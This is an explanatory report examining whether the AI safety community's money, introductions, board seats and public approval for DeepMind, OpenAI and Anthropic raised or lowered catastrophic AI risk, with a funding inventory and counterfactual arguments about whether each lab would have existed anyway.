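# Did the AI safety community's support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic raise or lower catastrophic risk?

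## The labs, their early supporters and the question

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. In their early years, all three had help from people who thought advanced AI might kill everyone or slip out of human control. These supporters provided money, staff, introductions and public approval, and people disagree about whether their support raised or lowered catastrophic risk.

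Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 (DeepMind, 2019), and Google bought it in 2014. In 2015 a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk started a rival, OpenAI. Its launch announcement described a non-profit with no need to earn a return, which hoped to become a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest (OpenAI, 2015). Musk says he backed it to offset Google's hold on the field. Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). So two of the three labs began as correctives to an existing lab or company, and each added a competitor.

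The safety community is the loose network of researchers, donors, writers and organisations who put catastrophic AI risk first. Many of them come from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism (described in an October 2026 AFP explainer carried in The Standard). Effective altruism uses evidence and reason to work out how a person's money and time can do the most good, and took shape in the late 2000s around charity evaluation and pledges to give. Rationalism grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Two of the largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026)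 names both men as patrons of effective altruism and reports that the movement's donors financed Anthropic's founding.

Any assessment of the safety community's effect depends partly on who counts as a member. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, that global health has for many years received much more of its money than AI has, and that Amodei, a key figure in its early days, now keeps his distance. If Amodei and his co-founders count as members of the safety community, then the community itself founded Anthropic. If they do not, its part was limited to the money and people it sent them. The broader definition increases both the credit and the blame, so an assessment has to use the same definition for both.

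Catastrophic risk here means the probability that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a disaster of similar scale. It excludes lost jobs, biased software and the ordinary benefits of AI, such as better medicines. The definition also leaves out the dispute, widely reported in 2026, in which Trump administration officials and some technology executives accuse the community of exaggerating the danger. Readers who think the danger is close to zero will find little at stake in the answer.

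### Three hopes

The supporters feared advanced AI but had three reasons to back the labs building it. They hoped to gain influence inside a lab, to have a safer lab lead the field, and to supply money that would otherwise come from people who did not care about safety. Supporters often held these hopes together, but each rests on different assumptions and can fail separately.

Open Philanthropy hoped that funding OpenAI would let it influence the organisation from inside. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, and *OpenAI General Support* (2017) states that the main benefit would come from the partnership and not simply from the money. The foundation reasoned that a few companies were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought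 OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description. Such companies would probably be essential to technical safety research, to the standing of safety work among AI researchers, and to policy discussions once powerful AI came near. If it came within twenty years, the foundation thought, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. A funder close to OpenAI could also respond to situations nobody could predict in 2017. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

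The argument selects a lab because the lab is pushing AI forward, and it is strongest if powerful AI arrives soon. But that is also when pushing AI forward loses the most time to prepare, and the foundation's text does not weigh that loss. The omission would be minor if the foundation thought its money made no difference to OpenAI's speed, but serious if the money or the endorsement did. The hope behind the grant has lasted. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was joining its board.

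The hope for a safer leader has two versions, one of which concerns research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers must work on the most capable models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, researchers have to see how those methods change as models grow, and convincing evidence of danger, if there is danger, will probably have to come from large models. On this argument, some institution must both train such models and put safety first. Anthropic adds that if the problem proved close to unsolvable, its job would be to show this and sound the alarm.

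The other version concerns competition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay from a blog widely read in the community, contrasts companies racing to be first, which have little time for long-term worries, with a single team that has a clear lead and can study safety at its own pace. On this view, careful teams that are ahead should keep their lead. The essay also warns that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most capable of shame, which it takes to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps explain why so many people who feared the technology stayed on friendly terms with the companies building it.

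Founding another lab serves the research version because it puts one more cautious institution near the frontier, but it works against the competitive version because a lead shared among three companies is no longer a clear lead. In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic accepts that safety-motivated research could speed the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls the matter a balancing act. As an example of restraint, it reports that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Members of Anthropic's founding team had already done much to advance the frontier before they proposed to be careful there. According to the statement, they had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how AI improves with more computing power and data, and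 had led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI.

Tallinn, more than any other early supporter, hoped to influence the labs through money. He became interested in AI risk in 2009, when, as a sceptic, he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at an airport restaurant. He went on to back both DeepMind and Anthropic, and told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". Investors in a young company get some say over what it does. If a worried investor takes part of a funding round, less of it goes to indifferent investors, and the company hears more about safety when it makes decisions.

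An investor worried about AI risk displaces careless money only if others would have bought the same shares. In that case the investment does not make the lab bigger or faster, and any influence that comes with it is a gain. Otherwise, it pays for more AI development. Tallinn recognized this when he led Anthropic's first large funding round, saying that a lab focused on safety was welcome but that "this is proliferation". As a safeguard, he argued for a board member he trusted to represent his worries. By 2023 he was calling his original plan a failure.

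### The charge

Critics say that the support started a race to build powerful AI, or made an existing race faster and more crowded. Much of this criticism comes from inside the community. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the view that the community and its ideas played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three labs and had a large effect on when advanced AI would arrive. The same passage adds, with a good deal of uncertainty, that a world without any of the three would be preferable.

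One often-repeated piece of evidence is a February 2023 tweet by Altman, reprinted in Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He added that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The tweet is a poor measure of Yudkowsky's influence, because he was by then a prominent critic of OpenAI and the newsletter interprets the tweet as a riposte. It also mixes support with influence through ideas. Helping DeepMind to its first funder, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh – or is it?* also credits to Yudkowsky, meant making an introduction and so counts as support. Writing essays that made Altman want to build AGI is influence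 through ideas, which the community would have had even if it had never helped a lab. An account of the support should leave that influence out, or else include the good that the same ideas did.

A fuller version of the charge appeared in 2026 in *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. It argues that researchers who called their work alignment helped all three companies push towards AGI, and excused this by reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Such reasoning is easy to bend, it says, because a person can always dwell on the possible futures in which their own work looks useful. The essay does not say that the speed-up was bad for the world, because its author does not trust himself to judge on that scale. It claims only that people who keep producing the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power. Whether to trust people is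 a separate question from whether their actions raised the risk, so a reader could accept the essay's whole history and still leave the question of risk open.

Some defenders say that without these labs, a large technology company or a financial firm with no interest in the danger would have led the field. Others doubt that the world would have used extra years well, since few people prepare for a technology that has not yet appeared. Defenders also argue that anyone who blames the community for the labs must also credit it with making the danger a public subject.

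The critics have also argued that the labs received more than money. Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noted that the 2017 grant of $30 million was small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's first donors had announced, so OpenAI presumably wanted something besides cash. He concluded that OpenAI was getting the approval of a safety-minded foundation. If he was right, an account that counted only dollars would miss much of what the foundation gave.

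### The net account

The net account compares two worlds, one in which the community gave the support and one in which it did not:

*net effect = catastrophic risk with the support − catastrophic risk without it*

A positive result means that the support raised the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is now 12 per cent. If it would have been 10 per cent without the support, the support added two percentage points. If it would have been 15 per cent, the support removed three, although a 12 per cent chance is still dreadful. People who disagree widely about the level of risk can therefore agree on whether the support raised or lowered it.

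The term on the right is a counterfactual, the outcome if the community had withheld its support. Specifying it means accounting for how other people would have responded. Another investor might have stepped in, or a founder might have stayed at Google. The outcome also depends on whether the donors would have kept their money or spent it on safety research elsewhere.

A good or bad outcome will not settle whether the support raised or lowered the risk, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A driver who takes a detour around roadworks cannot judge the choice from her arrival time alone. She also needs to know how long the main road took that evening, and she can ask somebody who drove it. Nobody has seen how AI would have developed without the support. The support may have lowered the odds of a disaster that happens anyway, or added a danger that we escape by luck.

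The same gap appears in Open Philanthropy's plan for reviewing its grant, which was to ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. Only the second question concerns the grant's effect, since OpenAI could have been a positive force even if the grant had changed nothing. The foundation also noted that it had at first disagreed with OpenAI about whether spreading AI widely was wise, and that OpenAI's later writing had moved closer to its own view. That shift came before Karnofsky joined the board, so his board seat cannot have caused it. Later changes are harder to attribute, and a comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* notes that it is difficult to establish what difference any one board member made.

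Estimating the two terms requires establishing what each lab received and whether it would have existed anyway. It also requires establishing how much sooner the support brought dangerous capabilities, what safety-minded staff changed inside the labs, what safety work investment returns paid for, and how much independence the supporters lost through their ties to the labs. Anyone putting a number on the total effect must then divide credit and blame among many contributors. Honest and well-informed people disagree about whether the support raised or lowered the risk. Someone who thinks that Google or another giant would have built the same systems at nearly the same pace will tend to find that the support lowered it, while someone who thinks the support brought powerful AI forward by years, and that the world would have used those years well, will tend to find that it raised it.

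## What each lab received

We need a list of the support before we can compare a world with it to a world without it. Each entry needs the date, the giver, the form of the help, its size, its share of the lab's funds, and the purpose the giver or lab announced. The share often matters more than the amount, because a sum that looks trivial beside a lab's later budget may have paid for a fifth of its work in the year it arrived.

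| Lab and date | Giver | Form of support | Amount | Share of the lab's funds | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Introduction to the investor Peter Thiel | No money | None | None on record |
| DeepMind, before the 2014 sale | Jaan Tallinn's fund | Shares in the second and third rounds; a board seat | Not public | Unknown (about 1% of the company's shares) | To displace money that doesn't care about safety |
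| OpenAI, July 2015 | Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah | Conversation at a founding dinner | No money | None | To work out what kind of organisation could make AI beneficial |
| OpenAI, from its founding | Elon Musk | Donations and office rent | $38 million to $45 million | About a third of all donations to the non-profit | To build a competitor to Google |
| OpenAI, March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | General-support grant, with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky | $30 million over three years | About a fifth of all donations | A partnership on safety and governance |
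| OpenAI, around 2018 | Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm | Donation | Not public | Unknown | None on record |
| Anthropic, May 2021 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Shares in the first round | Part of $124 million | Unknown, though Tallinn led the round | Research on steerable, interpretable and robust AI |
| Anthropic, 2022 | FTX, Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange | Shares without votes | About $500 million | About 70% of all the money raised by then | Infrastructure for studying the safety of large models |
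| Anthropic, 2022 | Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Shares in the second round | Part of the remaining $80 million | At most 11% of all the money raised by then | As for FTX |

Musk's place in the safety community is doubtful because, although he feared advanced AI, he also wanted a rival to Google. The community supplied at least half of what OpenAI raised as a non-profit if his money is counted, and a little over a fifth, plus whatever Alameda gave, if it is not.

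### DeepMind

The AI safety community's early support for DeepMind was largely Yudkowsky's introduction of its founders to Thiel, a technology investor who backed them in 2010. Yudkowsky's ideas had also influenced Shane Legg, one of the founders, but this report counts only the introduction as support.

The usual evidence for the introduction to Thiel is thin. Altman credited Yudkowsky in his 2023 tweet, but Altman had no part in DeepMind, and press reports tend to repeat the story in a line. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman and Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind are better sources to check it against, because both writers interviewed people close to the events. In Mallaby's account, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people took DeepMind's goal seriously, and by late 2012 he would put in no more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.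 His support therefore lasted about two years, after which DeepMind's shortage of money pushed it towards the sale to Google. Musk, who had also invested, may have hastened that sale by boasting of his stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive.

Tallinn played a smaller part in DeepMind than many accounts suggest. His fund stayed out of the Series A, the first of the lettered funding rounds and the riskiest for investors. It joined the Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn has corrected the impression, given by some histories, that he and Thiel launched DeepMind together. But his small stake understates his position, since Semafor also describes him as an early board member, and directors take part in decisions that a 1 per cent shareholder does not.

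### OpenAI

The first entry for OpenAI is a dinner that Altman arranged in Menlo Park, California, around July 2015, as Greg Brockman recalls in *My path to OpenAI*. The guests included Amodei, Christiano and Olah, three researchers with ties to the safety community, along with Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher who became a co-founder. They discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could best make it beneficial. They concluded that it had to be a non-profit working at the cutting edge, and that hiring the best researchers from scratch was "not obviously impossible". Brockman volunteered that night to work on the project full-time.

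It is hard to judge how much the three researchers contributed. The dinner did not create the idea for a lab, because Altman already had a plan for one and had told Brockman on the June call that the lab's purpose was to build safe human-level AI. Brockman does not record what each guest advised, and a guest could have argued against the plan. Their earlier contribution is clearer. Amodei and Olah had given Brockman his first reading on the subject, and Christiano, a friend from college, was now working in the field, which Brockman took as a strong signal.

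The amount Musk gave OpenAI is the most disputed number in the inventory. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, and promised by email to cover whatever nobody else provided. In a March 2024 statement, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk had earlier claimed to have donated $100 million, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. He then told CNBC that the figure was something like $50 million, according to The Tribune, which added that TechCrunch, a technology news site, could trace only about $15 million to him with certainty in official filings.

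Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a better estimate. He accuses Altman and Brockman of cheating him out of $38 million in donations, California Insider reports. Musk had an incentive to claim as much as he could prove and OpenAI to play the sum down, yet their figures differ by no more than $7 million. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* reports that Musk testified at the 2026 trial to giving $5 million a quarter and helping in kind by paying $3 million a year in rent for the lab's main office. It is unclear whether either side's total includes the rent.

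OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, but the foundation offered general support instead, so OpenAI could spend the $10 million a year on anything, including research that made its systems more capable. In return, Karnofsky and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups focused on risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The foundation disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and two of the lab's researchers.

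With its board seat, the foundation may have bought a vote on the decisions it most feared, those about releasing dangerous technology. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. He proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to follow. OpenAI published his email in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The foundation would have had this vote if the final bylaws kept the clause.

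The foundation expected readers to ask why this grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It wrote that it would accept a small chance of a very large effect, and that explaining its full reasoning would be prohibitively difficult. It also said that it usually avoids providing too large a share of an organisation's funding, but was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had significant other funding.

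That funding proved less dependable than the foundation assumed. Musk withheld his donations later in 2017, during a fight over control, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. Altman later testified that the lab was running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it sought, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. If Open Philanthropy paid its usual $10 million that year, it supplied about a fifth of the total. The same account lists Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research among the major donors, so his money reached OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

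The grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion announced, but about 22 per cent of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI received. This weakens Benjamin Ross Hoffman's inference that OpenAI wanted something other than cash from so small a grant. OpenAI may have wanted the foundation's approval too, but by late 2017 it needed the money.

In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run over the following year. One annual instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of the total. The grant did not stay important for long. OpenAI had already concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, according to Courthouse News's account of Altman's testimony. The grant is about 0.2 per cent of that sum.

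Tallinn offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and regularly met Amodei and others there, but he never put money into OpenAI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a funder later called Polaris Ventures), James McClave and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The company did not publish how much each investor contributed, and the announcement mentions further investors without naming them. Schmidt is hardly a member of the safety community, so the community provided only part of the money, but the size of that part is unknown.

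The announcement described the purpose as computationally intensive research on large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. Amodei expected the company to focus on research at first, but he also said this research should allow Anthropic to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. The backers knew from the start that they were funding capability as well as safety.

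Tallinn chose not to take a board seat and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Tallinn has since suggested that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a large part in the early strategy. If he is right, the first investors also gave the company patience, which a table of sums does not show.

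The second round was far larger. In 2022 Anthropic, which had about 40 staff, raised $580 million to build experimental infrastructure for studying the safety of large models. The round was led by Bankman-Fried, who was then one of effective altruism's most prominent donors and later went to prison for fraud at FTX. FTX spent about $500 million on Anthropic shares, roughly 70 per cent of the $704 million raised in the two rounds. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, alongside McClave and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

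FTX's investment was the largest in the inventory, but its shares carried no votes. The $30 million to OpenAI came with a board seat, and Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board with a stake of about 1 per cent. Many early supporters hoped that money would buy influence over a lab, but ranking the three labs by dollars received would put them in the wrong order of influence.

### Approval

The clearest written example of approval is Open Philanthropy's grant page, where the foundation wrote that it and OpenAI's leaders appeared to be "highly value-aligned". OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

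Tallinn's praise for Anthropic was more grudging. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but that he was not sure anyone should be doing such work. He has also written that the names of sympathetic investors plausibly helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, although he was unsure. He hesitated to invest because doing so might signal approval, and he discussed the problem with Yudkowsky and a colleague beforehand. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime participant in the community's debates, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or get involved in work that he thought raised catastrophic risk.

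Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger of AI that far exceeds human ability, is often credited with drawing Musk and Altman into the subject, but the direct evidence is slight. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* states that both men read the book and met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The timing fits an email in the same post from May 2015, in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. But Altman's stated reason for acting was Google, and a reader of Bostrom could as easily have concluded that nobody should start another lab. The book belongs on a separate list of ideas, with Yudkowsky's influence on Legg.

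### Errors in the count

The most common mistake is to record a promise as a payment. OpenAI's founding donors together pledged $1 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes this as Musk's own commitment to give up to $1 billion over time. His email about covering any shortfall makes the confusion understandable, but he gave less than $50 million.

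Double entries are harder to spot because each record is accurate. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, each list a $30 million grant to OpenAI on the same terms. Both records describe a single grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended and Good Ventures funded. Good Ventures also appears in the list of OpenAI's major donors from the 2026 trial, so one gift can appear in three places. A researcher who added the $1 billion pledge to both grant records would credit the community with giving OpenAI $1.06 billion. OpenAI's own figures support no more than $75 million, including Musk's donations but not Alameda's.

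Intermediaries cause the same problem. Cause IQ, a database of non-profit finances, lists a grant of $16,028,500 to OpenAI from YC Org, a non-profit linked to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Fidelity Charitable, another of OpenAI's major donors, distributes money for account holders whose names may never become public. If Musk or anyone else on the list gave through either intermediary, adding up the list counts that money twice. It is safest to list each payment under the original donor, and to leave it unassigned if that donor can't be identified.

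Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic's second funding round, about a year after Tallinn and others had paid for the company's start. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* dates FTX's purchase to 2021, the year of the first round, which could lead readers to merge the two rounds and count him among the first backers. The date matters because Anthropic had already raised $124 million when he invested, so his money went to a lab that was already funded.

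After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy arranged to sell most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, with nearly $500 million coming from a company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. The money went to FTX's estate rather than to Anthropic, so it does not count as funding the lab received.

Approval that leaves no record is the hardest support to measure, and career advice is the main example. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has advertised jobs at the labs on its public job board. A researcher could count those listings, but not the private conversations in which a mentor told a graduate that joining DeepMind or OpenAI was a good way to reduce the risk, or a sceptic heard that the people running a lab were trustworthy. This support should be entered as "some, size unknown", because treating it as zero biases the whole account towards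 support that was recorded.

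## Whether the labs would have existed anyway

Defenders of the support often argue that the labs would have existed anyway. This defence combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The existence claim is that someone would have founded the lab and kept it alive without the community. The timing claim is that the lab would have reached the frontier about as soon. The character claim is that it would have had much the same leaders, legal structure and attention to safety. If the community had refused to help Anthropic, for example, the company might still have opened, but not until 2023 and with a venture capitalist chairing its board.

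If the existence claim is false for a lab, its supporters share responsibility for everything the lab has done, good and bad. If only the timing claim is false, they are responsible for speeding it up. If only the character claim is false, they changed who controlled a lab that was coming anyway, which is what Tallinn and Open Philanthropy said they wanted. Supporters therefore can't rely on all three claims and also take credit for improving the labs, because if all three are true, the support did no harm but also no good inside the labs.

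### DeepMind

The claim that the labs would have existed anyway is weakest for DeepMind, because it sought funding when hardly anyone was offering it. Thiel was drawn to a goal that others dismissed, which suggests that few other investors would have taken his place. Nobody knows whether Hassabis and Legg could have reached Thiel, or an equally eccentric investor, without Yudkowsky's introduction.

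Four years later, DeepMind had several potential buyers. In Mallaby's history, Hassabis was not eager to join Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and DeepMind was short of money. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but it was doubtful that he could raise enough without Thiel. Google won mainly because it could credibly promise the computing power Hassabis wanted.

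The bids are poor evidence that DeepMind's founders could have found a rich backer by about 2014 if they had failed to find one in 2010. The bidders in 2014 wanted a company with a team and several years of research, both of which Thiel's money had helped pay for. They might not have backed two researchers and an entrepreneur with only a plan. Without the introduction, DeepMind might have started a few months later with another investor, or its founders might have joined a large company's research group and never run a lab of their own.

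The claim that DeepMind would have had much the same character without the safety community holds up better. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, the enthusiasts for runaway machine intelligence with whom Yudkowsky associated. Hassabis still believed that safe AI would most likely come from a single team, and he imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it. Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an ethics and safety board. The founders did not get these convictions from being introduced to an investor. Tallinn's board seat could have changed DeepMind's character, but there is little public evidence that it did.

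### OpenAI

Musk said during his legal fight with Altman that he would have created a non-profit, open-source foundation with or without Altman or Brockman, according to TechYes' *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own* (2026). He says in TechYes' *Musk recalls meeting Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, in an argument, called him a "species-ist" for worrying that AI might wipe out humans.

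Musk was accusing Altman of betraying a charity, so he gained by presenting OpenAI as his own creation. Altman had the opposite incentive, so his account is more useful. In a 2023 podcast, soon after Musk had launched a competing company, Altman still called him "a talent magnet and attention magnet" in OpenAI's early days (Fortune, 2023). Altman had a plan for a lab before the July 2015 dinner, so he would probably have started something without Musk. It would have had less money and more trouble hiring leading researchers from Google. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a lab like OpenAI would have existed anyway, but whether the community's support affected when it started depends heavily on whether Musk counts as a member.

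Replaceability is the ease with which another donor, investor or employee would have filled the same place. The most detailed argument about it concerns Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, and took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in replies to a question about what the foundation had done with its board seat. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, wrote that people were wrong to think it had helped OpenAI come into existence. After rereading messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he gave "effectively 0% of the probability mass to OpenAI not starting up". He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, though its first donors might instead have committed more.

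His estimate of zero is surely right, because OpenAI had announced its launch more than a year before the grant, so the grant could not have decided whether it started. But an anonymous commenter pointed out that most critics have a different scenario in mind, in which OpenAI had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and so moved more slowly. The commenter also asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat, which seems like a sacrifice, if it had equally good offers that did not require one.

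Moskovitz replied that start-ups normally give board seats to large early investors, and that OpenAI had not given this one in exchange for being rescued. He recalled that Altman would have loved to have the foundation involved but would not have minded if it declined. He agreed that OpenAI would have found a roughly equal investment elsewhere. He hoped the foundation's involvement had slowed AI development, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped up development.

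OpenAI's later shortage of money makes that account harder to accept. Even if the 2016 invitation was casual, the money could still have mattered in 2018, when the lab raised only about half of what it sought. Moskovitz also mentioned that OpenAI could "in theory" have drawn on the up to $1 billion its first donors had promised, but it received about $135 million. A commenter on Hoffman's 2017 essay had already warned that the pledged money might not be in OpenAI's bank account, so $30 million could be a larger share of its usable money than it appeared.

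Musk's withdrawal later in 2017 is the best test in OpenAI's history of whether its donors were replaceable. The lab survived losing its largest donor, and Reid Hoffman stepped in with funding, as Moskovitz's view would predict. But donors did not replace the whole sum, and OpenAI had to raise much more from investors. Losing Open Philanthropy as well would probably not have closed the lab, but it would have left it with even less money in an already poor year.

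#### The runway argument

Another commenter argued that a year with less money could have mattered a great deal. A young lab must produce something impressive before its money runs out to attract the next investor, and nobody in 2017 could predict which experiments would work. If an expensive experiment failed, whether the researchers adjusted it and tried again or gave up might depend on how much money was left. With less funding, OpenAI might not have produced a result striking enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion in time.

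The commenter illustrated this with an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a winning ball, which represents a super impressive model. A lab that can afford *n* draws has this chance of at least one success:

*P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

If a lab had no other money, $30 million would buy a 26 per cent chance. OpenAI received about $105 million from other donors, which would buy a 65 per cent chance, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant raises that to 74 per cent. If all $1 billion of the pledges had been available, the grant would have added less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The commenter also noted that the increase must be small if the lab has access to much more money.

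The numbers come from a deliberately extreme model in which OpenAI places 135 independent bets. In reality, it spent much of its money on salaries. The urn model still shows that the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI could have called on the pledges. Moskovitz's position is strong if it could have and weak otherwise, and most of the pledged money never arrived.

Moskovitz objected to a single threshold at $1 billion. He argued that if the $30 million mattered, OpenAI needed only to raise another $30 million when the money ran out, at whatever valuation it could get, and a much less impressive model would have been enough for that. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI lab that Open Philanthropy had considered as a possible third on its short list with OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote that Vicarious kept raising money while it was a pure research lab because somebody got excited about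 the story and it met smaller milestones along the way. The commenter answered that research meant to advance the state of the art is less predictable than most start-up work. That does little to answer the Vicarious example, since Vicarious was also doing research. But Vicarious is only one lab, and labs that failed to find investors are easy to forget.

If OpenAI's yearly spending was about what it raised in 2018, just under $50 million, the grant paid for roughly seven months. The journalist Karen Hao writes in her book on OpenAI that most of Microsoft's senior executives already supported investing in the lab, but Bill Gates did not. A bot that played the video game *Dota 2* and a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube had not impressed him. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him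 an enlarged version of GPT-2, the lab's second large language model. That persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2, and GPT-1 had attracted barely any attention. So if Moskovitz is right that the grant postponed the fundraising, OpenAI might otherwise have approached Microsoft with less to show. It could still have reached a deal, since Gates was the only holdout, but perhaps for less money. Moskovitz treats an earlier fundraising as evidence that the grant did not speed OpenAI up, but raising money earlier could equally have left OpenAI with a smaller computing budget just before it trained GPT-3. This argument depends on a rough estimate of the lab's spending, and a small shortfall might have been easy for Reid Hoffman or another donor to cover.

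Moskovitz's preferred alternative, in which OpenAI creates its for-profit company sooner, also contradicts the character claim, because OpenAI would have been a different organization, answerable to investors earlier. The foundation may deserve some credit for the delay. Without the grant, Karnofsky would also have had no seat on the board, where, according to Moskovitz, he made room for concerns about safety and governance.

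Karnofsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI is probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whichever company would be doing similar work in its place. He was close to the people he was judging. He had been an OpenAI director, and the grant page disclosed that he lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. His comparison assumes that one company of about the same size would have taken OpenAI's place. It would be the wrong comparison if that place had stayed empty for a few years.

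Hoffman argued in 2017 that if the donation materially scaled up OpenAI, the foundation had paid to enlarge an organisation that he thought increased the risk. If it did not, his point about the foundation's approval still stood. Moskovitz, in his defence, accepts that the money was replaceable. He then has to defend the approval separately, because another donor's money would not have sent the same message to safety-minded researchers. One of Hoffman's readers doubted that OpenAI needed the message, since it had famous founders and was getting all the talent it wanted.

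### Anthropic

Tallinn made the most sweeping claim about replaceability in a 2025 reply to Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against the labs who had written a long critique of Anthropic. Tallinn wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have financed Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thought the founders preferred his money, but he was certain they could have set up the company and raised an equivalent sum just as easily without it, perhaps at a better valuation.

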